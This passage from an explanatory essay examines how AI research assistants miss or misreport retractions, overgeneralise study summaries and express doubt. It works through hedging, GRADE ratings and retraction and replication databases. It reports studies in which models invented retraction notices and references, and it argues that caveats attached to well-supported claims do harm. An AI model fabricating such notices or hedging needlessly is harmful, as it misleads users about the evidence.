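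These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group. A model might also answer yes to two-thirds of claims from sound papers, and some retracted claims are true. The clearest error concerned a paper on a supposed early species of cheetah, known from a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery. The journal had retracted the paper in 2012, but the model still answered yes to its claim. Its answers were more cautious about medicine. The five claims they cast doubt on every time were all about health, and three were about Covid-19.

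A request to rate a paper doesn't mention retraction, so the model may have had the information and not used it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about retraction directly. The models had no web access and received the titles and abstracts of 161 of the same high-profile papers, all retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

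All three models identified the same 14 papers. Independent guessing would have produced less than one such match, so the models had learned something. But their explanations usually got the details wrong. When they missed a retraction, they often answered that nothing in the supplied text indicated one, as if they had been asked only about the abstract.

False alarms were rare. On a comparison set of 34,070 papers, almost none of them retracted, the models gave 28 false alarms in nearly 49,000 usable answers based on titles and abstracts, or about 0.06%. Some included an invented notice, such as one naming the works from which a sound mathematics paper had supposedly copied text, equations and figures.

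Even a tiny false-alarm rate matters when retractions are this uncommon. Suppose 200 of 100,000 papers are retracted. Models that catch 15% of them, the average in Thelwall's test, would flag 30 retracted papers and about 57 sound ones, so only about a third of the warnings would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because the 161 retracted papers in the test were famous.

Chatbots wrongly flag papers as retracted much more often when the author has a bad reputation. In a 2025 experiment described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted papers by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other researchers called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers.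 They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of those by the other J. Boldts. The chatbots' answers seem to have depended partly on who wrote the paper. An author's record is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't justify telling a user that a journal has retracted a particular paper.

Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later and got different answers, including a new kind of reply that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless. Such a reply could still help a user who then looks the paper up, unless the chatbot says the same about every reference.

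### Why the training data lacks the warning

A model's training data can't include retractions issued after its cutoff date, but this explains few of the failures. Of the 217 papers in the first test, only eight (4%) first drew serious public concerns after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. In the 2026 test, journals had retracted every paper at least nine months before the models' cutoffs.

A more likely cause is that a paper and its retraction notice are separate documents. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text that developers use for training. It contains about 12,200, roughly a third of those searched for. For 79% of a sample of 145, the collection didn't mention the retraction. If a model trained on peS2o alone, its training text therefore wouldn't identify most of these papers as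 retracted. Models also train on other text, and Gracia doesn't show that any model's mistakes come from this collection. An AI model did nearly all of the study's reading and classifying, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools.

Even if a retraction notice is in the training data, the model has to connect it to the paper. Thelwall suggests that models may lose this information, or store it in a way that a prompt with the paper's title and abstract rarely retrieves.

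Models can use a label when they have one. In October 2026, Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from European Union law, one containing an error and the other its official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When both passages were dated and the correction was labelled as a correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. The labelled task was easy, and legal corrections aren't retractions, but the result fits the very low ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave to the two retraction notices.

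### Search tools with incomplete records

Retrieval should solve the problem, since a tool that can look up a paper can also check whether it has been retracted. The broadest test so far is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues in May 2026. Between June and September 2025, they asked the free versions of nine tools about 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

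| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers cited without a warning in overviews |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools built for research are at the bottom of the table, but the first column is a strict measure because one wrong answer out of five counts as a failure. The second column is closer to what happens when someone explores a topic without suspecting a problem. Consensus and ScienceOS did no worse there than Claude and Perplexity, though a tool could also avoid an error by not finding the paper at all. With 15 papers, gaps of two or three could easily be chance. All of these versions are now old, and paid versions may have done better.

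AI research tools miss retractions partly because they lack retraction data. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the answers mentioned a retraction. After Consensus added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited only 5 of the same papers in August.

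How publishers mark a retraction also affects the result. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three models which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of those answers. Grok 3 mentioned it in 32 of 69 such answers. DeepSeek-v3 invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so its results are of little use here. None of the models called any of 20 sound papers retracted. ChatGPT-4o's rate of about 62% is far better than the results from memory, perhaps because the researchers had found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction". Models may miss more retractions when the title contains neither word.

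In 2025, the librarian Aaron Tay compared how AI search tools handled a famous retraction and an obscure one in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Undermind missed the famous retraction and caught the obscure one, because only the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title that Undermind received. Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the famous paper, which other articles had discussed, but summarised the obscure one without a warning. Tay suspects that it relied on remarks in citing papers. That approach will fail for most retractions, since citing papers seldom mention them.

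The Deep Research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini caught both cases. They search the general web, where they found a Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. Scopus AI, which Tay tried only on the famous paper, left it out of its results. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but they show that a tool that catches a famous case can still miss an obscure one.

### Warnings that never reach the answer

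Some tools have a paper's retraction in their metadata but still fail to warn the user. Tay found that the ordinary search page of scite, a citation database, labelled the famous paper as retracted, while scite's AI assistant summarised it without mentioning the retraction. A developer who checks only the search results would miss this failure.

AI tools can also miss retractions in uploaded files. Tay gave a PDF of the obscure paper to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM and asked for a summary. None of them warned that the paper had been retracted. That is understandable for a clean copy saved before the retraction, although o3 could have searched the web. But Tay also uploaded a version with a large "RETRACTED" stamp across the page, and the summaries still didn't mention it. The tools often didn't report the stamp unless the user asked whether the paper was retracted.

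Copies of retracted papers often lack a retraction stamp, because researchers post their papers on preprint servers and personal websites, where a journal's notice may never appear. Publishers also use several labels, including "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", for problems that vary widely in seriousness. An assistant will miss some warnings if it looks only for the word "retracted", and will raise false alarms if it treats every label as a retraction.

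### Evidence from late 2026

No systematic test of tools from the second half of 2026 seems to have appeared by early December, so the failure rates above are best read as describing earlier tools. The problem hasn't disappeared, though. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper retracted in 2017. When they asked about TIGIT, a molecule that regulates immune responses, its "one authoritative citation" was a paper retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

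McIntosh and Agrawal report only these two cases and don't name the model version, so we can't tell from them how often current tools fail. The cases are still worrying, because both questions asked for trustworthy work and the retractions were two and nine years old.

### What a retraction says about a claim

Missing a retraction is an error, but so is treating every claim in a retracted paper as false, because journals retract papers for many reasons. For the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, the reasons given in the notices included errors or unreliable results (27%), paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review (22%), image problems (17%), plagiarism (11%), duplicate publication (10%), and falsified or fabricated data (7%). *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 notices and classed 1,540 papers, about 9%, as retracted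 for fraud, a category that included manipulated images.

A retracted paper's findings can still be reliable. If the psychologist in the walking example had copied her literature review from someone else, a journal might retract the paper, but the copying would not change how many words her 80 students recalled. If she had published the same experiment twice, the result would be as reliable as before, though an assistant should count it once. Thelwall and colleagues point out that findings can also remain fully supported despite an ethical violation. Journals had retracted and then replaced or republished 26 of the 219 papers in their original set, so the new version may be the right source for those findings.

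When a paper is retracted because of problems with its data, it stops counting as evidence, and the claim returns to the probability it had without the paper. In the earlier example, a significant result with a p-value close to 0.05 raised a hypothesis's chance of being true from 20% to about 37%. If the data behind that result are unusable, the chance returns to 20%, not to zero. If the journal retracted the paper only for a plagiarised introduction, the chance stays near 37%. In either case, other studies can still support the claim. An assistant should therefore report that the paper was retracted, why, and whether any independent evidence remains.

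### Unreliable papers that journals never retract

Retractions are so rare that the lack of one is very weak evidence that a finding is sound. An assistant that caught every retraction would still let through nearly all findings that fail to replicate. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retractions, says the retraction rate measures "cleanup" rather than how much bad research remains, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026).

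Part of the gap comes from what journals can prove. Direct authorship misconduct accounted for less than 2% of the nearly 15,000 retraction records, mostly in computer science, that Sokolov compiled. People sell places on author lists in private, so the true share could be much higher.

Most unreliable findings involve no misconduct, though, and journals don't normally retract a paper because its findings failed to replicate. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Researchers published many supportive experiments and reviews before a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little sign of the effect. An assistant that retrieves only the earlier papers will find consistent support for the idea, and a retraction check won't reveal the problem.

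Asking a model to find the errors itself was no substitute in Thelwall's 2026 study. Thelwall gave the same three open-weight models thousands of articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its methods. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of articles in every journal, and GPT OSS flagged at least 80% in all but one, so their warnings would not help a user choose between papers. Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand and found many wrong or trivial, with two plausible problems in 30 articles.

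## How should a research assistant express doubt about a finding?

Unlike Gemma 3's near-universal warnings, a useful expression of doubt tells the reader what is uncertain, how uncertain it is and why.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a 70-year-old asks an assistant whether walking would help her memory, and it finds the invented walking study. It could be unsure about any of these:

- **Whether the paper reports this.** The assistant may have read only the abstract, or be relying on a review or on its training data.
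- **Whether the claim is true.** The paper plainly reports an advantage of 1.5 words, but from 80 students and with a p-value of 0.03.
- **Whether the claim applies to the user.** Walking could help students memorise a word list and still do nothing for an older woman who forgets names.

If an assistant writes "Research suggests that a short walk might help your memory", the user can't tell from "might" whether the assistant skimmed the paper, doubts the result or doubts that it extends to people her age.

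The distinction matters because each doubt calls for a different response. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure it has described the paper correctly, the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a true claim has a 40% chance of carrying over to older people. If these are independent, the chance that everything holds is 19%. The chance is also 19% for a different claim that the assistant is equally sure it has described correctly, if that claim has a 20% chance of being true and would certainly carry over if true. In the first case, the user should look for a study of older adults. In the second, such a study would probably be a waste of her time, because the effect is unlikely to exist.

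An assistant that is unsure what a paper reports should open it before hedging, since that usually settles the question. It can then state the result firmly and express doubt only about whether the effect is that large and applies to other people: "In one experiment, students who walked for ten minutes recalled 14 words out of 20, and students who sat recalled 12.5. The study was small and didn't include older adults, and larger repeats usually find smaller effects."

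### How summaries become too broad

Language models often remove the limits that authors put on their claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a claim as broad if it did any of the following:

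- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "statins reduce heart attacks"
- reported the result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad claim. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
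| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

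Specialists' summaries of the full articles, written for doctors in the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, contained broad claims about as often as the articles did. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain them. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the events are common. Llama 3.3's odds ratio for abstracts was 39, but its medical summaries contained broad claims only about four and a half times as often as the originals (89% against 20%). An assistant that repeats "39 times" without mentioning odds would make the same kind of mistake as the press release about citations.

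The measure also counts changes of tense. One model was marked as overgeneralising for changing "coffee did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to coffee "does not significantly increase" them, although few readers would be misled. Other changes were more serious. One abstract reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg was safe and feasible in patients who had run out of conventional options, but DeepSeek's summary called it "safe and effective".

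Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original authors' wording and didn't ask whether the evidence justified that wording. Of the 200 abstracts, 54% already contained a broad claim, so a faithful summary would often repeat the authors' overstatement. An assistant therefore has to check its wording against the study's sample and design as well as the abstract.

Several of these models are already out of use. ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A later experiment, reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), used ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but it tested how the models rate claims, not how they summarise papers. The researchers took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each: a bare generalisation, one in the past tense and one with a hedge. They asked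 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees and the two models to rate the claims on five-point scales.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated bare generalisations about 0.2 points less credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.69 points more credible. Both models also rated the claims as applying to more people. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, only 6% of the human participants chose the bare generalisation, but ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers, often because it was clear and direct. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as the humans did. These results make overgeneralised summaries from ChatGPT-5 more likely, but only a test of its summaries could show how common they are.

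### How readers respond to hedges, numbers and ranges

In the same experiment, careful wording had little effect on credibility. Compared with bare generalisations, readers rated hedged claims 0.14 points less credible out of five, and past-tense claims 0.05 points more credible. They also applied hedged claims less broadly, by 0.30 points, and past-tense claims by 0.36. An assistant can therefore narrow a claim without making it less credible by writing "walkers recalled more words" instead of "walking improves recall".

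The type of hedge seems to matter too. About two-thirds of the human participants (64%) preferred "this study suggests". Many disliked "might", and one objected that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all". But Peters and colleagues combined the two wordings in their ratings, so the experiment can't show how much each one reduces credibility.

Another weakness of words for probability is that people interpret them differently. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that laypeople in 24 countries took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

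Expressing uncertainty in numbers doesn't seem to damage trust much either. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. So "between 0.2 and 1.0 extra words" is a better way to report the larger walking study than "a possible small improvement".

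Experiments with language models show that wording affects how much readers trust an answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

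First-person hedges may work especially well. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

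These last two experiments tested questions with known answers, where the doubt is about whether the model is right. When a finding is doubtful, the model may still describe the paper perfectly. "I'm not sure" would then wrongly suggest doubt about the description, and it would be more accurate to say "the study had only 80 participants."

### What to borrow from GRADE

Medicine has a shared method for expressing this kind of doubt. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel gathers all the studies on a question and rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It does this separately for each outcome, because the evidence that a drug prevents strokes may be much better than the evidence about its side effects.

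Randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then looks for five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one or two levels each. For the walking study, they might look like this:

| Reason to lower certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The walkers chatted with a friendly experimenter while the sitters waited alone |
| Inconsistency | Other laboratories get very different results |
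| Indirectness | The participants were students, but the user is 70 |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8 words |
| Publication bias | Laboratories that found no effect never published |

A panel can also raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses produce bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer is strong for the first two reasons, although nobody randomly assigned people to smoke.

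If the walking study is the only evidence, the certainty of the answer to the 70-year-old's question starts at high and drops to low, one level for imprecision and one for indirectness. The 1,000-student replication would remove most of the imprecision but none of the indirectness, because it also tested students.

GRADE would have helped an assistant express doubt about the vitamin E finding. The two observational studies would have started at low certainty, and their large size would not have raised it. An assistant that treated a large sample as sufficient evidence would have been far more confident in the finding.

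The most useful practices for an assistant to borrow are giving the reason for a low rating and using a fixed vocabulary. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, recommend plain statements for high certainty ("the drug reduces strokes"), "probably" for moderate, "may" for low, and an explicit statement of great uncertainty for very low. "May" then means the same thing in every answer, as long as the assistant explains it or the user learns it.

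GRADE's starting point for randomized studies can mislead outside medicine. Most laboratory experiments in psychology randomize participants, so they would start at high certainty, yet only about half of such findings replicate. Many should be rated lower for imprecision and suspected publication bias, but that will happen only if the assistant checks for both. GRADE also relies on the reviewers' account of each study, so it doesn't cover the risk that a model has misread a paper. And a panel that doesn't know about a retraction will rate the evidence too highly.

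Researchers only partly know whether models can make these judgements. In the 2025 medical test described earlier, models were too trusting of weak studies. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers research on whether microbes cause cancer, is more encouraging. Where the models' ratings of the strength of evidence differed from the experts', two Gemini 2.5 models were slightly lenient and GPT-5 was slightly strict. Finding specific errors was harder. A human reviewer had found four mistakes in the presentation of results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each caught one, and the other models caught none. Three of the models found errors that the human had missed, but two models also reported errors that were invented or distorted.

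### A single score or a statement of reasons?

An assistant could instead show one number beside each claim, such as 62 out of 100. A score is quick to read, a user with 500 papers can sort by it, and researchers can test whether it is well calibrated. A paragraph of reasons is harder to test, and those reasons may not be the ones that led to the assistant's judgment. In the experiment on prestige, models told to ignore prestige mentioned it far less often in their explanations but were still influenced by it.

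The philosopher Lee (2026) argues against such scores in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*. People give a measure built for one purpose a grander name, then use it for purposes it doesn't suit. The impact factor, for example, began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. It became known as a measure of "scientific impact", and committees then used it to judge individual papers and researchers.

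Lee sees the same risk in a 2020 machine learning model from the team that built the text-based psychology model described earlier. It was trained on replication teams' own verdicts, which counted 39% of the studies in the 2015 psychology project as successes. Pooling the original and replication data gives a success rate of 68%, and some epidemiologists consider this method a better guide to whether to believe a claim. A score trained on the teams' verdicts would be much too pessimistic as an estimate of success by the pooled measure, although both measures are called "replicability".

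Lee also describes the reasonable reply that pooling brings back the original literature's bias towards significant results. The choice between the measures depends on what the reader wants to know and how biased the literature is, and a score given without explanation leaves out both considerations.

A score also doesn't show why a claim is in doubt. A claim that nobody has retested might get 50, and so might one with two large replications that succeeded and two that failed. The first claim needs a replication, but a fifth replication of the second might not help much, because someone needs to work out why the existing results differ.

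One or two sentences explaining the doubt serve ordinary users better than a score. The assistant can add a number when it has a tested basis for it and names the event the number refers to, as in "roughly a one-in-four chance that a repeat of the same size would find a significant effect". A score is the practical choice for sorting hundreds of papers, as long as the user can open it to see the reasons.

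### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude, the company's model, for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". The document also rejects what it calls epistemic cowardice, which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people.

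Its rules on deception are just as relevant to summaries. Under these rules, Claude must not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and it should volunteer information that the user would want. If a user asks what the 2008 walking paper found, "walkers recalled 1.5 more words" is true, but an assistant that knows about the 2022 replication and leaves it out would probably break both rules.

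OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It lists several sources of uncertainty, including outdated information and limits to the model's knowledge or reasoning. None of them quite covers the case where the model has read a paper correctly but the paper may be wrong. On disputed topics, the assistant should give views attention in proportion to how widely accepted they are and how strong the evidence for them is.

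A widely accepted finding can have weak evidence behind it. The 2014 nausea guideline, for example, confidently described the drugs as safe, but journals have retracted many of the trials in the review it relied on. If a user asks about that evidence, the assistant should explain what the guideline recommends, which trials were retracted and what evidence remains. The retractions are a good reason to doubt the guideline's confident claim about safety, but they don't show that the drugs are dangerous, so they are no reason to tell a patient to stop taking them. Care also matters because, as Anthropic points out, Claude talks to so many people that pushing its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

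OpenAI also tells the assistant not to express its own uncertainty in percentages unless the user or developer asks. This partly conflicts with the evidence that readers misjudge verbal probabilities, but the assistant can still give a base rate or a confidence interval, because these describe the research rather than the model's confidence. It can do so in conversational language, for example by saying "About half of comparable findings hold up."

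These documents set goals that models may not meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as defining how the company wants its models to behave. The standards also change. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### When to hedge and when to be plain

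OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An assistant can't decide when to hedge from the ranking alone, because the decision depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

Suppose a confident answer earns 2 points if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, a hedged answer earns or loses 1, and no answer scores 0. If p is the chance that the claim is right, a confident answer scores 2p − 4(1 − p) on average, and a hedged one scores p − (1 − p). The confident answer is better when p is above 75%. If a confident mistake could injure someone and loses 10 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to 90%. A hedged answer is better than no answer whenever p is above 50%.

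By this standard, an assistant should never state an untested psychology claim as plain fact, because the field's base rate is 50%. A successful high-powered replication can raise the probability to about 98%. The assistant should then state the claim without a hedge, even when the stakes are high, though it may still need to give a smaller effect size than the original paper did.

Too much doubt is harmful. If an assistant writes "some studies suggest this may help" about a drug that several large trials have confirmed, it implies that the evidence for the drug is no better than the evidence for vitamin E, and a patient may decline a treatment that works. If it adds the same caveat to every claim, the caveat doesn't distinguish weak findings from strong ones, just as a forecaster who always answers 50% doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Users may learn to skip all caveats,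 including the one about a retracted trial.

Companies have noticed that users dislike needless hedging. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Those are the right aims, but ratings of how pleasant an answer is to read can't show whether the removed caveats were unnecessary. A developer could compare how often the model hedges about claims that failed to replicate and about claims that replicated, since a good update should widen the gap between the two rates.

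### Three answers about ego depletion

Ego depletion, the theory that self-control is limited, is a good test case because the original work is famous and there is a lot of later evidence. Suppose a manager who believes willpower runs out during the day asks whether to schedule difficult decisions in the morning.

*Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) made the idea famous. In one experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes and resist chocolate gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for students who could eat the chocolate. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger, Wood and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 (Cohen's d). With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had just used self-control would do worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 67% of the time.

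Three joint projects then tested the idea with many laboratories following a shared plan:

| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04, not significant |
| Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06, not significant |
| Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10, significant |

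An effect of 0.06 would lower the 67% to about 52%, barely different from a coin toss. Defenders objected that the task in the 2016 project was too mild to tire anyone. That objection is weaker against the 2021 project led by Vohs, a long-standing researcher of ego depletion, whose team chose its procedures with specialists' help. In *Self-control and limited willpower*, Baumeister, André and colleagues (2024) still consider the effect well established and favour longer, more demanding tasks.

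An assistant that relied on fame might reply:

> Yes, ego depletion is one of the most influential findings in psychology, and hundreds of studies support it. It makes sense to schedule important decisions early, before willpower runs out.

The answer accurately describes the finding's influence but omits the three projects that best test the claim. It also treats the number of studies as proof, although many small studies can share the same publication bias.

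A dismissive assistant might reply:

> No. Ego depletion has been debunked. Willpower doesn't run out, so the time of day makes no difference.

This answer is closer to the best evidence on short laboratory tasks, but it is too confident. One of the projects found a small effect, and none of them tested a full day of decisions. People can also get tired for reasons unrelated to the theory, so even completely refuting it wouldn't show that time of day makes no difference.

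A better answer would be:

> I wouldn't reorganise your schedule because of this theory. In a well-known 1998 experiment, people who had resisted chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle, and many small studies reported similar effects. But three large projects, with more than 7,000 people in total, found a very small effect or none. Those projects used short laboratory tasks, so it's still unclear whether a whole day of hard decisions wears people down. If your team prefers mornings, that's a good enough reason to choose them.

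In this answer, the assistant states firmly what the studies found, expresses doubt about the theory and acknowledges that the studies provide little evidence about a working day. In GRADE's terms, one could defend moderate certainty that short tasks have little or no effect on later self-control, and very low certainty about office schedules. The assistant also gives the manager a decision that is easy to reverse if it turns out badly.

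A psychologist planning a new experiment would need a longer answer that includes the effect sizes and the dispute about which tasks are demanding enough. The assistant should change either answer if people in a large, preregistered study show a clear drop in self-control after working hard for several hours.

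## What should be trained into a model, and what should it look up?

An assistant should look up whether a journal has retracted or corrected a particular paper and whether anyone has repeated the study, because the answers can change at any time. A good answer about ego depletion in 2015 would have been out of date a year later, when a project with 23 laboratories found almost no effect. General habits of weighing evidence, such as doubting a p-value of 0.04 from a small sample, change slowly enough to train into a model. The reasons for trusting the 23-laboratory project over one small experiment, for example, were the same in both years.

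A model's memory is a poor substitute for lookup. Without providing any documents, Gracia asked five models 59 questions about passages of EU law that officials had published with an error and later corrected. Of the answers that committed to one version, 45% gave the erroneous one. Only one of the 295 answers amounted to "I don't know." Lookup works much better, at least for retractions. Gracia randomly drew 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free index of research, contained 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted.

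### Retraction records

The main public list of retractions is the Retraction Watch database, which held more than 63,000 retracted articles in February 2026, according to TUHH (2026), a technical university in Hamburg. Crossref, the organisation that registers papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs) for publishers, bought the database in 2023 and made it free. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, each entry includes the paper's title, authors, journal and DOI, the relevant dates, the reasons for the retraction, and the type of notice (retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement). Retraction Watch staff check entries by hand and update the data every working day.

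A developer can download the whole file and match DOIs against it, or query Crossref's API, which lets programs request records. The API stores a retraction in the record of the retraction notice, which points to the DOI of the retracted paper, so a program has to search for notices that point to the paper. On Crossref's forum, a user who searched for all retractions by Australian authors in 2022 got three results, probably because the filter applied to the notices and not to the papers. A developer should test any such query on a few papers known to be retracted before taking an empty result to mean that a paper hasn't been retracted.

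Even a correct query will miss some cases. Crossref warns that the file covers corrections and expressions of concern less completely than retractions. Databases also differ in which papers they mark as retracted. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared four of them in *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* and found conflicts for 21% of the items that at least one marked as retracted. Scopus failed to mark 32% of the retracted items it covered, Crossref 7% and Web of Science 4%. Some of the conflicts were false alarms, since 59 of 201 items the team checked by hand were retraction notices, not retracted papers. Crossref has since added the Retraction Watch data, so it probably misses fewer retractions now.

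Retraction marks can also disappear. The same research group published a dataset of items that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but no longer marked in July 2024. A mark in any database is therefore a reason to open the retraction notice, and a saved copy of the list needs regular updates.

The absence of a retraction tells you less about a paper's reliability at some publishers than at others. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports rates from about 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi's mass retractions explain much of its rate, but a gap that wide probably also reflects differences in how hard publishers look for problems.

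### Replication records

FORRT's library, FLoRA, links original papers to later attempts to repeat them. Its search page, the Replication Atlas, covers 4,406 original findings, according to FORRT's *Browse the FLoRA Replication Atlas*. To find new entries, software searches titles and abstracts for studies that call themselves replications. It then uses a language model to extract the original study, the outcome and the sentence that reports it. The Research on Research Institute says two people check every entry.

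An assistant can query FLoRA by DOI through an API, and a person can paste a whole reference list into the Atlas. Each record lists the replications found, an outcome label (usually successful, failed or mixed) and the quoted sentence the label is based on. FLoRA contains no statistics, but FORRT's companion database, FReD, gives effect sizes, sample sizes and power for psychology and related fields.

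The labels are only a starting point. They follow the replication team's own account, and FORRT warns that one failed replication does not show the original finding was false. They can also cover several claims at once. In FORRT's *Has anything in your library been replicated?*, the 2010 paper on "power posing" is labeled both "failure" and "mixed". Its title claims effects on both hormones and risk tolerance, so a user needs to read the replications to learn which claim each one tested.

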